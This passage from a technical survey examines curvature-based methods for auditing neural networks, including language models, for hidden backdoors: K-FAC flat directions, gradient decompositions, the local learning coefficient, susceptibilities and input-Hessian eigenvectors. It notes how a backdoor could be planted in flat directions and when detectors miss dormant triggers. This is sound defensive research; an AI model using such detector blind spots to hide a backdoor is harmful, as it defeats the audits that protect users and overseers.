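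Low average curvature is therefore a sign that few inputs use a direction, and there is often a legitimate reason for this. A direction that is flat on ordinary text may help the model recite a memorized poem, do arithmetic or carry out a backdoor, or it may do nothing. A runtime detector that flagged inputs for activating flat components would also flag simple addition and subtraction problems, which activated these components more strongly than ordinary text did, as memorized passages do.

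Whether a weight direction counts as narrow also depends on the subset of inputs. The directions that arithmetic uses would be sharp on a subset made up mostly of sums. An auditor could therefore measure curvature on many legitimate specialties, such as arithmetic, chemistry and Welsh, and set aside every direction that is sharp on at least one of them. The remaining directions would still include all those that do nothing, and those used only by specialties the auditor forgot.

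Developers already use flat directions to store new behavior. *CrispEdit* (2026) describes a method that confines edits to directions with low K-FAC curvature so that a language model keeps its other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) does something similar for both learning and unlearning. If no allowed direction has curvature above $\kappa$, then under the K-FAC approximation a weight change $\Delta W$ in one layer raises the loss on the data to be preserved by at most

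$$\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\|\Delta W\|^2.$$

With $\kappa = 0.001$, a weight change of length 1 increases the loss by about 0.0005. An attacker could use the same technique to plant a backdoor that ordinary tests would hardly detect. This supports the argument by Keenan and colleagues that a backdoor can hide in flat directions, but it also shows that a harmless update can lie in them.

### Exact curvature in a small classifier

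K-FAC is least accurate for rarely used computations, so its errors might have distorted these results. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) avoided K-FAC by using networks small enough that each layer's Fisher matrix could be computed exactly. They trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions of the first layer, accuracy on photographs stayed near its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to about 30%. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the photographs from the noise images.

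In another experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature only on correctly labeled photographs, the sharpest directions across the whole network favored the true labels over the memorized wrong ones. When the sample included wrongly labeled photographs, the directions no longer separated the two. This is encouraging for an auditor, because a clean sample is easier to obtain.

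Bernstein and colleagues also measured directly how many examples use a direction. If $c_i$ is the curvature of example $i$ along the direction and there are $n$ examples, the participation ratio is

$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio distinguishes directions that have the same average curvature. A direction with curvature 0.1 on each of 1,000 examples and one with curvature 100 on a single example and 0 on the rest both average 0.1, but their participation ratios are 1 and 0.001. In the first layer of the network with noise images, the ratio was about ten times lower for the flattest directions than for the sharpest. Photographs contributed most of the curvature in the sharp directions, while noise images contributed most of it in the flat ones. In the network with wrong labels, however, correctly and wrongly labeled photographs contributed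 in the same proportion throughout the spectrum. Like average curvature, the participation ratio cannot reveal weights behind a closed gate if no input in the sample carries the trigger.

The team found that the directions a memorized example uses are not always unique to it. Removing the nine sharpest directions of a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images to 76%. Removing those of a single photograph left accuracy on the training photographs at 99.8%. The noise images evidently share some weights, perhaps those that respond to noise in general.

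The researchers caution that the pattern may change in larger models, or when the memorized content has meaning and is spread across many examples. They also ignored connections between layers.

### Local loss landscape decomposition

The methods described so far rank directions by their average effect and then check which inputs use them. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, which searches directly for directions that matter a lot for some inputs and little for others. L3D uses gradients instead of second derivatives.

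A model's output has no gradient when compared with itself, so L3D compares it with the output $y_r$ for another randomly chosen input. The gradient for input $x_i$ is

$$g_i = \nabla_w D\big(f(x_i, w),\, y_r\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. With one output and half the squared error, this equals $(f - y_r)\nabla_w f$, so the choice of $y_r$ affects the length and sign of the gradient but not which weights it involves.

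L3D then learns a set of weight directions, which the paper calls subnetworks, so that a few of them are enough to rebuild any gradient:

$$g_i \approx V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\text{in}}\,g_i.$$

Here $V_{\text{in}}$ measures how strongly the gradient involves each subnetwork, $\Lambda$ keeps the strongest and sets the rest to zero, and $V_{\text{out}}$ adds up the remaining subnetworks to rebuild the gradient. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, which is the length of the difference between the true and rebuilt gradients divided by the length of the true gradients.

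The gated model shows why this could help. At $x = 1$, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights $(a, v, u, b)$ is (1, 0, 0, 0) on clean inputs and (1, 1, 5, −5) on triggered ones. The directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 5, −5) are enough to reconstruct both gradients, and only triggered inputs use the second. That second direction contains the whole hidden branch, including the link between the gate and its output weight that a block-diagonal approximation loses. But L3D can learn it only if the data include triggered inputs.

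Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on tiny networks in which they knew what the subnetworks should be.

| Task of the network | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 5 inputs through 2 hidden units | 5 | 19% |
| Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs through 5 hidden units | 10 | 6.4% |
| Square each of 5 inputs, with 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% |

In each case, L3D found one subnetwork per input. For the weighted sums, the coefficients read off the subnetworks closely matched the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$). In another network, where 30 inputs were active only in groups of five, L3D found a subnetwork for each group. The 32% error is partly due to a setting that allowed each input only half a subnetwork on average.

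The team also moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time. Even large steps mainly changed the outputs that depended on that subnetwork. In the copying network, a long enough step entirely switched off the computation for one input. Directions found from gradients can therefore remain meaningful far from the trained weights, at least in networks this simple.

The trials on real models were brief. The team took a language model with 8 million weights trained on children's stories and decomposed one of its attention blocks into 100 subnetworks. The reconstruction error was 40%. Many of the subnetworks had a recognizable function, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". In one block of a small image classifier, the error was 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were never used.

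Completing "Thank you" is a far more common task than responding to a backdoor trigger. The ten language subnetworks that the team chose to display were active on 2% to 41% of inputs. L3D learned them from 10,000 short texts. If a trigger occurs in one text in 100,000, a sample of that size has a 90% chance of not containing it. Even if the trigger appeared once, its gradient could be part of the 40% that the subnetworks failed to reconstruct.

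Chrisman and colleagues suggest a variant that compares the outputs of two models on the same input. An auditor could apply it to a suspect model and the public model it came from. But a well-made backdoor leaves the two outputs nearly equal on clean inputs, so the gradient there would be close to zero.

### Larger decompositions

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that L3D rebuilds gradients, whereas related methods rebuild the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues used a method that rebuilds the weights to decompose an entire language model with 67 million weights. They split each weight matrix into simple components and trained a separate network to predict which ones the model needs for each token. Removing any combination of the other components should barely change the model's output.

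Without this last requirement, a method could invent one component for every training input and reproduce every output perfectly while revealing nothing about the model. To enforce it, the researchers let an optimizer search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded components. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original output, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Components that look irrelevant to an input can therefore still change the output drastically in the wrong combination. The researchers are unsure how much of this matters in practice, because such a search can also exploit random noise.

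A dormant backdoor would have to be somewhere in this decomposition, since the components and a remainder term add up to the original weights. But if no text in the sample activates the backdoor, the method cannot distinguish it from other unused weights.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, applied an idea similar to L3D to a model with 4 billion weights, but only to the 2.2 million added weights that held its fine-tuning. Rosser computed a gradient for each of 5,000 training documents and looked for directions that groups of documents share. Only five of the 500 directions had top documents with closely matching gradients, and one of these corresponded to simple arithmetic. Moving the weights along another direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%.

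The method is useful for audits because it finds behaviors that nobody thought to look for. But it requires the training documents, and Rosser notes that 5,000 of them may not cover rare behaviors. To save space, it also keeps only the 50 sharpest directions in each of the add-on's matrices, so it discards the flat ones, where a backdoor is more likely to be.

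## The local learning coefficient on chosen data

The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss exactly at the trained weights. If the second derivative is zero in some direction, the loss may stay constant however far the weights move that way, or it may start to rise a little further out, and the Hessian is the same in both cases. Large networks have many such directions. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, uses volume instead of curvature. It measures the volume of weights near the trained ones whose loss is almost as low.

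### Volume instead of curvature

Take all weights near the trained ones whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. If the loss curves upward in all $d$ directions, the volume of this region is, up to a constant,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx \frac{\epsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}},$$

where $\det H$ is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. As Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local*, a flat direction makes this product zero, and the formula breaks down. The general version is

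$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The lower it is, the more ways there are to change the weights without raising the loss. (The logarithm matters much less.)

A single weight $w$ with its minimum at zero shows what second derivatives miss.

| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width of region with loss below 0.0001 | Width with loss below 0.00005 | $\lambda$ |
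|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 1/4 |
| constant | 0 | unlimited | unlimited | 0 |

The Hessian at the minimum is zero both for $w^4$ and for a weight that has no effect on the loss, but the coefficient has a different value in each of the three cases. If directions do not interact, their contributions to the coefficient add up, so a model with $d$ weights and no flat directions has $\lambda = d/2$.

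In theory, the coefficient also avoids several of the Hessian's other problems. Rescaling two layers against each other changes the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the coefficient. In the gated model, the hidden branch has three weights, but the loss on triggered inputs restricts only one combination of them, so the coefficient is 1/2 however strong the backdoor is. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows that changing the proportions of different inputs leaves the coefficient unchanged as long as no kind of input disappears, so triggered inputs would count in full even if they were one in a million.

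With no triggered inputs at all, the hidden branch contributes zero, just as it does to the Hessian.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead sample weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$ and record how much the loss rises. They sample from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right),$$

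where a larger $n\beta$ favors weights with low loss and a larger $\gamma$ favors weights close to $w^*$. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples by taking noisy gradient steps of size $s$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \tfrac{s}{2}\big[n\beta\,\nabla L(w_k) + \gamma(w_k - w^*)\big] + \sqrt{s}\,\xi_k.$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Compute the gradient on a random batch and move slightly toward lower loss.
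3. Pull the weights slightly back toward $w^*$.
4. Add random noise $\xi_k$ to every weight and record the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

The result is the estimate

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\overline{L(w_k)} - L(w^*)\big).$$

The multiplication converts a rise in loss into a count of directions. For a loss of $\tfrac12\mu w^2$, perfect sampling gives

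$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma},$$

which is close to 1/2 if the curvature $\mu$ is large and close to 0 if it is small. For $w^4$ without the pull toward $w^*$, the estimate is exactly 1/4.

How steep a direction must be to count toward the coefficient depends on $n\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$ in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. With these values, a direction with curvature 6.7 contributes about 1/4, half the maximum. The table applies the formula to the hidden branch of the gated model, with the model's own output as the label.

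| Slice and loss | Top eigenvalue | Exact coefficient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All triggered, squared error | 51 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| All triggered, logistic, $v=5$ | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| All triggered, logistic, $v=10$ | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.0007 |
| One triggered input in 100,000, squared error | 0.00051 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |

Saturation and dilution therefore affect the estimate, even though they do not affect the exact coefficient. A larger $n\beta$ would help, but it requires smaller steps and longer runs.

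### Choosing the data and the weights

Wang and colleagues introduced two refinements of the local learning coefficient. The data-refined coefficient uses the loss on a chosen slice of data, such as computer code, instead of the loss on the training data. The weight-refined coefficient varies the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The two can be combined to measure how tightly code constrains a particular head.

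Measuring components one at a time can miss a computation that two of them share. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output $a + b - ab$ with $a = b = 1$. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Each weight alone has a coefficient of zero, the same as a weight that does nothing, while the pair has a coefficient of 1/2, even though its Hessian is also zero. A search of single components could miss a backdoor with a backup copy in the same way.

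### Two induction heads

Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. They first sorted the heads by function. Two are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", these heads raise the probability that "Potter" comes next. Three others attend mainly to the previous or the current token. The remaining eleven have memorized common token sequences, some of them with gaps, which Wang and colleagues call multigrams.

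The team then estimated each head's coefficient at many points during training. Heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves, and a clustering algorithm given only the curves recovered the types. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many multigrams. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) also reports a higher coefficient with memorization, in small transformers that first learn a general method for regression problems and later switch to memorizing the problems in their training set.

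On general text, the two induction heads ended training with nearly identical coefficients. On code from GitHub, one had a significantly higher coefficient, which suggested that it had specialized in the repetitions typical of code.

To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head, replacing its output with its average over the dataset, and looked for the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation, special characters and repeated syntax. The heads' curves on code also peaked several thousand training steps apart. Ablating the heads at different points in training confirmed that they had developed at different times.

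The team also scored the transformer against the predictions of a one-layer model, which can learn only simple multigrams. Late in training, the coefficients of several first-layer heads, measured against these predictions, fell, although the heads still seemed to specialize in multigrams. The researchers suspected that the heads had begun to pass information to the second layer, and further ablations supported this for a head that closes nested brackets. The coefficient helped find a computation that nobody had described before, which is closer to an auditor's task than confirming a known one.

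The estimated coefficients for the induction heads were higher on code than on general text. If the trained weights are at a minimum for both slices, a head's exact coefficient cannot be higher on code than on general text that includes such code, because the larger slice imposes all the same constraints. The estimates therefore probably reflect how strongly code constrains these heads, which the Hessian also measures, rather than how many directions it constrains.

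### Compared with Hessian measures

An appendix to the paper compares the coefficient with the trace and the rank of the Hessian. According to the appendix's overview, the coefficient "consistently outperforms" both, but the detailed results are more mixed.

For the whole model, the Hessian trace marked two of the transitions between stages of training and missed another. For single heads, it partly separated the types of head, but one induction head looked much like the multigram heads. On code, the trace was too noisy to add any information. The researchers called that result inconclusive, partly because some earlier runs with less computation had been less noisy. They could not estimate the Hessian's rank reliably, since it depends on an arbitrary threshold for which eigenvalues count as zero.

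At the end of training, however, the Hessian trace ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the coefficient did, and so did an ablation that replaces a head's output with its output on another input. The coefficient's advantage was the shape of its curves over training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final model alone. A developer who has saved copies of a model throughout training can plot these curves, but an outside auditor usually has only the finished model.

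### When the weights are not at a minimum

The estimator assumes that no nearby weights have a lower loss than the trained ones. This assumption is doubtful during training, and even more so on a slice that differs from the training data. If the sampler finds weights that have a lower loss on the slice, the average loss falls below the starting loss and the estimate turns negative.

Ji and colleagues work this out for one weight with loss $\tfrac12(w - b)^2$ and a trained value of 0, so that the slice's own minimum lies at a distance $b$:

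$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta}{2(n\beta+\gamma)} - \frac{(n\beta)^2 b^2 (n\beta + 2\gamma)}{2(n\beta+\gamma)^2}.$$

With Wang and colleagues' settings, the first term is 0.065 and the second is $3.66\,b^2$. The estimate is negative when the minimum is more than 0.13 away. At smaller distances it is positive but too low, so the error is harder to notice.

The trained weights would not be at a minimum of the loss on triggered inputs with correct labels. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the changed model's predictions with the original model's predictions instead of the labels. The trained weights are then at a minimum on any slice of the data.

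### How far the sampler can be trusted

Wang and colleagues trust only the order of the estimated coefficients in transformers, not their values. They think a head with a higher estimate than another probably has a higher true coefficient too.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested this kind of sampling on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices and whose exact coefficients are known from theory. The largest had about 100 million weights. Plain SGLD could be accurate on average, but many runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. A variant called RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step for each weight to the size of recent gradients, worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked the coefficients correctly.

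RMSProp-SGLD also fails more visibly than plain SGLD. When Hitchcock and Hoogland applied both samplers to attention heads in a four-layer transformer, too large a step made RMSProp-SGLD return no number, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong one. Plain SGLD was accurate at moderately degenerate weights but gave values that were too low at highly degenerate ones, so a measured difference between two models could come partly from the sampler. No existing theory explains why the samplers work as well as they do.

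Wang and colleagues used plain SGLD. If the loss were quadratic, their step size would be stable only along directions with curvature below about 127, but the largest eigenvalue they saw during training was about 5,000. So when all weights were free to move, the samples must have left the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Their conclusions about the induction heads are more reliable than their estimates of the coefficient, because the ablations don't depend on the sampler.

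Ji and colleagues examined how far samples travel in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. They therefore kept their samples within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, and measured all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 points in training on the task of predicting the right closing bracket.

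Inside this region, the estimates measured almost only second-order curvature. At one typical setting, the correction from fourth-order terms like $w^4$ was 0.03% of the estimate. The number of directions that counted kept growing as the team made the measurement more sensitive, because the eigenvalues decline without a gap. In this model, at least, the local learning coefficient's theoretical advantage over the Hessian made no practical difference near the trained weights.

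Estimates from samples that left the region reflected more than curvature, but most of the extra signal was a trend that all components shared. The one exception was that, unlike any strictly local measure, these estimates rose and fell with the model's ability to keep track of the last open bracket.

The team also compared estimates from a more careful sampler with the effect of removing each component from the final model. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Results for single components were misleading in the first layer, where the eight heads could largely replace one another. A related curvature measure, summed over these heads, tracked the effects of removing them one at a time but not the effect of removing all eight at once.

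### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, take the idea of chosen data a step further. They ask how a component responds when the mix of data shifts slightly toward a slice. Let $q$ be the original data, $q'$ the slice, and $(1-h)q + hq'$ the mixture. If $\phi_C$ is the rise in loss when only the weights of component $C$ move, its susceptibility to the slice is

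$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; L_{q'} - L_q\big),$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over sampled weights. This is roughly the rate at which the component's refined coefficient changes with the data. The second form is convenient because it requires samples for the original data only. One checks whether the changes to $C$ that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on the slice by more than usual.

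Susceptibilities can also be computed for single tokens. After each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means damaging the head tends to make the token less likely, so the head normally supports that prediction. A positive value means the head normally suppresses the token.

Baker and colleagues used the same kind of two-layer transformer and measured the response, or susceptibility, of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets. They ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the patterns that explain most of the variation. The first pattern was common to all heads and concerned where words begin and end. The second separated the five heads involved in induction from the other eleven in all four training runs they examined. Susceptibilities take more computation to measure than the effects of ablation, but individual susceptibilities were almost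 uncorrelated with those effects, so the two methods measure different things.

This result used measurements from the end of training, not curves over time, which makes susceptibilities more practical for an auditor than the refined coefficient. But the second pattern explained only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, even though repeated sequences are common in ordinary text. If one token in 100,000 followed a trigger, the response to it would have to be about 20 times as strong as a typical one to explain 0.4% of the variation.

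The method scales to larger models. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to measure all 384 heads of a model with 1.4 billion weights at one point in training. They do not expect principal component analysis to be enough for models of that size. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) instead groups tokens by their susceptibilities and reports 510 interpretable clusters in a 14-million-weight model. About half match features found by sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting activations. Reward models score answers during the training of chat models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models and applies this approach to one with 9 billion weights. A reward model's bias can be an unwanted conditional behavior, but it shows up on ordinary inputs far more often than a secret trigger does.

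### No test on a planted trigger

No published study appears to have tried the refined coefficient or susceptibilities on a planted trigger. The closest work, by Keenan and colleagues, detects backdoors with a related statistic, the covariance between the losses of individual examples. The experiments on induction and brackets show that sampling can separate computations that a model uses all the time, but it is unknown whether sampling can find one that is almost always dormant.

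A first test would take little compute. One could plant a trigger in a small transformer and estimate every head's coefficient, using the same matched slices and clean twin that a fair comparison of Hessians needs. Estimating coefficients for pairs of heads would help avoid missing a mechanism that has a backup copy in another head. Repeating the test on checkpoints from training would show whether the final model is enough to detect the trigger.

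Removing the triggered prompts would make the test much harder. The sampler could then detect a branch behind a closed ReLU gate only by moving the weights far enough to open the gate by chance. In the gated model, this requires the threshold $b$ to fall from its trained value of 1 to below zero. With $\gamma = 200$, samples of $b$ typically stay within 0.07 of 1, so the gate practically never opens. If they typically strayed by 1, about one sample in six would open it. But changes of that size to every weight could also damage the rest of a large network, and that damage would affect the estimate too.

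## Curvature with respect to the input

The input Hessian describes how the loss curves when only the input changes, whereas sampling varies only the weights. It has one row and one column for every number in the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so its input Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, however many weights the network has. Each eigenvector also has 3,072 numbers, so a researcher can display it as a picture and look for a trigger.

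For squared loss and a single output $f$, the Gauss-Newton part of the input Hessian is $\nabla_x f\,\nabla_x f^\top$. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is $\|\nabla_x f\|^2$, and the corresponding eigenvector is the pattern of pixel changes to which the output is most sensitive. The rest of the input Hessian is the model's error multiplied by the Hessian of $f$ with respect to the input.

Granziol and Flynn explain why a backdoor might be visible here. A trigger is often a small change to the input, such as a few white pixels, but it greatly raises the loss under the correct label. If the loss has almost no slope at the clean image, curvature must account for the rise. For a trigger that changes $s$ pixel values by $a$ each and raises the loss by $\delta L$, the curvature in that direction is

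$$\lambda = \frac{2\,\delta L}{a^2 s}.$$

If changing four input values by 1 each raises the loss by 8, the curvature in that direction is 4. If the trigger changes 400 values by 1 each, a curvature of only 0.04 gives the same increase, so small or faint triggers should be easier to find than large, bright ones. Averaging over clean images need not weaken this signal as it does for curvature with respect to the weights, because the same trigger works on nearly every image.

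The calculation assumes that the loss follows a parabola all the way from the clean image to the triggered one. Granziol and Flynn found that a parabola fit well in a classifier with a single layer of weights. The assumption fails when the trigger acts through a ReLU that is inactive on the clean image, because a small change in the input does not activate it.

### A cluster of poisoned examples

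Granziol studies the question in kernel ridge regression, which serves as a model of very wide networks. This method makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training example:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (K + cI)^{-1}y.$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples, and $y$ contains the labels. A larger $c$ keeps the coefficients $\alpha$ smaller.

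Suppose an attacker adds $m$ examples at nearly the same point $\zeta$, all with the same false label $y_t$. If $k(\zeta,\zeta) = 1$, their coefficients add up to $y_t S$, where $S = m/(c+m)$. With $c = 10$, ten poisoned examples give $S = 0.5$ and ninety give 0.9. At a triggered input $x_0$, the poison changes the prediction by $\Delta f = k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_t S$. If the poison also dominates the slope there, the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part is

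$$\Lambda = R\,(\Delta f)^2, \qquad R = \frac{\|\nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\|^2}{k(x_0,\zeta)^2}.$$

For a given kernel factor $R$, an attack with a tenth of the effect therefore leaves a hundredth of the curvature.

With a linear kernel, $R$ does not shrink as the triggered input approaches the cluster. It does with the kernel that Granziol calls exponential and most textbooks call Gaussian,

$$k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right), \qquad R = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4},$$

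where $r$ is the distance between the triggered input and the cluster, and $\ell$ is the length scale over which similarity fades. The table uses $\ell = 10$, $S = 0.9$ and $y_t = 1$.

| Distance $r$ | Kernel factor $R$ | Change in prediction | Input curvature from the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.0030 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.000009 |

At $r = 1$ the backdoor works almost perfectly but causes only 1/37 of the curvature it causes at $r = 10$. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime, because the triggered input is almost a copy of the poisoned examples. The poison adds a hill to the function $f$, and a near-clone is close to the top, where the hill is high but nearly flat. If ordinary inputs had a curvature of 0.001, the poison would stand out at $r = 10$ but not at $r = 1$. Adding more poisoned examples wouldn't help the defender, because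 $S$ cannot exceed 1.

The last row matters for an auditor who has only clean inputs, because the poison adds almost no curvature at inputs far from the cluster either. The curvature peaks at $r = \ell$, partway up the hill. Similarly, in the gated model, near variants of a trigger could produce more curvature than the trigger itself.

The formula for $\Lambda$ leaves out the second part of the Hessian, which is zero when the label is the model's own output. With the correct label, this part adds about −0.008 to the curvature at $r = 1$, a hundred times the size of the Gauss-Newton part. It is nearly the same in every direction, so it doesn't help identify the trigger.

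### Features that collapse by class

In a deep network, the relevant distance is between features, the activations just before the last layer. Toward the end of training, the features of each class tend to cluster around their mean, a pattern called neural collapse. Poisoned images carry the target class's label, so training pulls their features toward that class. The features of a new image with the trigger end up close to those of the poisoned images, even if the images look nothing alike.

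Granziol measured this in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Without the trigger, the average features of the nine other classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8 units and made each class more tightly packed.

This is evidence for collapse, but it doesn't show that the network is in the near-clone regime, which depends on the ratio of $r$ to $\ell$. The curvature with respect to pixels also depends on how strongly the features respond to each pixel. Granziol leaves open how much the remaining spread in the features affects the theory.

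### Looking for the trigger in an eigenvector

Granziol and Flynn first tried the method on handwritten digits. They put a tiny cross in the corner of 10% of the images that did not show a 0, and labeled those images 0. In a single-layer classifier, the top eigenvector of the input Hessian clearly showed the cross, and the second looked just like the top eigenvector of a clean model. Subtracting the poisoned part of the top eigenvector from each image before classification was an effective defense and reduced accuracy only slightly.

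Granziol then trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a small L-shaped trigger. The experiments cover two kinds of defender, both with access to the poisoned model's weights. One also has clean data, and the other has the poisoned training data. The results were qualitatively similar. The case with clean data is closer to a pre-deployment audit, since the defender has no triggered input.

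When enough training images carried the trigger, a noisy copy of the L appeared in the top eigenvector, in the right place. If training included random cropping and flipping, the L could appear elsewhere. Granziol also tried a trigger that warps the whole image too slightly for people to notice. With only 0.1% of images poisoned, the top eigenvector already showed a grid pattern. This fits the calculation that faint triggers require high curvature, though Granziol calls the observation anecdotal.

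As the poisoned fraction grew, the attack with the L became effective before the top eigenvector showed the trigger. Granziol and Flynn had observed the same lag when reducing the fraction in CIFAR-10 networks, where the signal vanished well before the attack failed. At one learning rate, poisoning just 0.1% of the images gave a success rate of 77%, although at a third of that learning rate it gave only 2%. The lag is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that near-clones are the cause, because curvature that grows with the square of the effect would also be hard to see in weak attacks.

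For CIFAR-100, when the defender had the poisoned data, the top eigenvector stopped aligning with the trigger at high poisoned fractions, although the attack still worked. Granziol suspected that the trigger had moved to another eigenvector. With 2% of images poisoned, the second eigenvector matched the trigger best, with an overlap of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 3%, the first eigenvector was again the best match, with an overlap of 0.50. A defender should therefore inspect several eigenvectors. Calculating the overlap requires the trigger, so a real auditor would have to recognize a suspicious pattern by eye, preferably next to eigenvectors from a clean model. This would be harder in larger networks, since Granziol and Flynn found that the picture of the trigger became less precise from digits to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet (1.2 million photographs).

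### The price of flattening the input

A developer can penalize sensitivity to the input during training by adding $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|^2$ to the loss. Granziol proves that in kernel regression, a larger $\kappa$ always reduces the model's capacity to fit data, including legitimate data. The table shows how much this penalty hurts deep networks when 2% of the images are poisoned.

| $\kappa$ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
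|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor but left accuracy almost six percentage points lower than the weakest penalty did. Granziol recommends longer training to recover the accuracy, but this also brought back most of the backdoor. At an accuracy of about 79%, the attack succeeded 72% of the time after the shorter training and 71% after the longer training.

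The penalty's effect on detection is less clear. In the kernel model it acts like a longer length scale, which Granziol says makes the near-clone regime harder to reach. But in the formula for $R$, doubling $\ell$ at a fixed distance divides the kernel factor by 16, so a backdoor that survives would be harder to detect. In the CIFAR-100 networks, however, a penalty of 10,000 raised the best overlap at 2% poisoning from 0.38 to 0.95.

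### Scoring memorized examples

Input curvature on a single example avoids dilution, because the slice contains nothing else. Researchers have used it to find training images that a classifier memorized. The standard they compare it with is a leave-one-out score that Vitaly Feldman proposed:

$$\text{mem}_i = \Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{S\setminus i}(x_i) = y_i].$$

Here $h_S$ is a model trained on the full dataset $S$, and $h_{S\setminus i}$ is one trained without example $i$. If models give a mislabeled photograph its wrong label 98% of the time after training on it and 3% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.95. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang needed thousands of training runs to estimate these scores for a whole dataset.

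A cheaper score comes from Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, and requires only one training run:

1. Pick a random vector $v$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, one for each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image $x$, and again at $x + hv$, with $h = 0.001$.
3. Square the length of the difference between the two gradients.
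4. Repeat with ten random vectors and average the results.
5. Average over all epochs of training.

The result estimates the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian, up to a constant. For example, if the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 along the two pixel axes, $Hv$ is $(\pm3, \pm1)$ and its squared length is $9 + 1 = 10$ for every choice of $v$. Squaring prevents positive and negative curvature from canceling.

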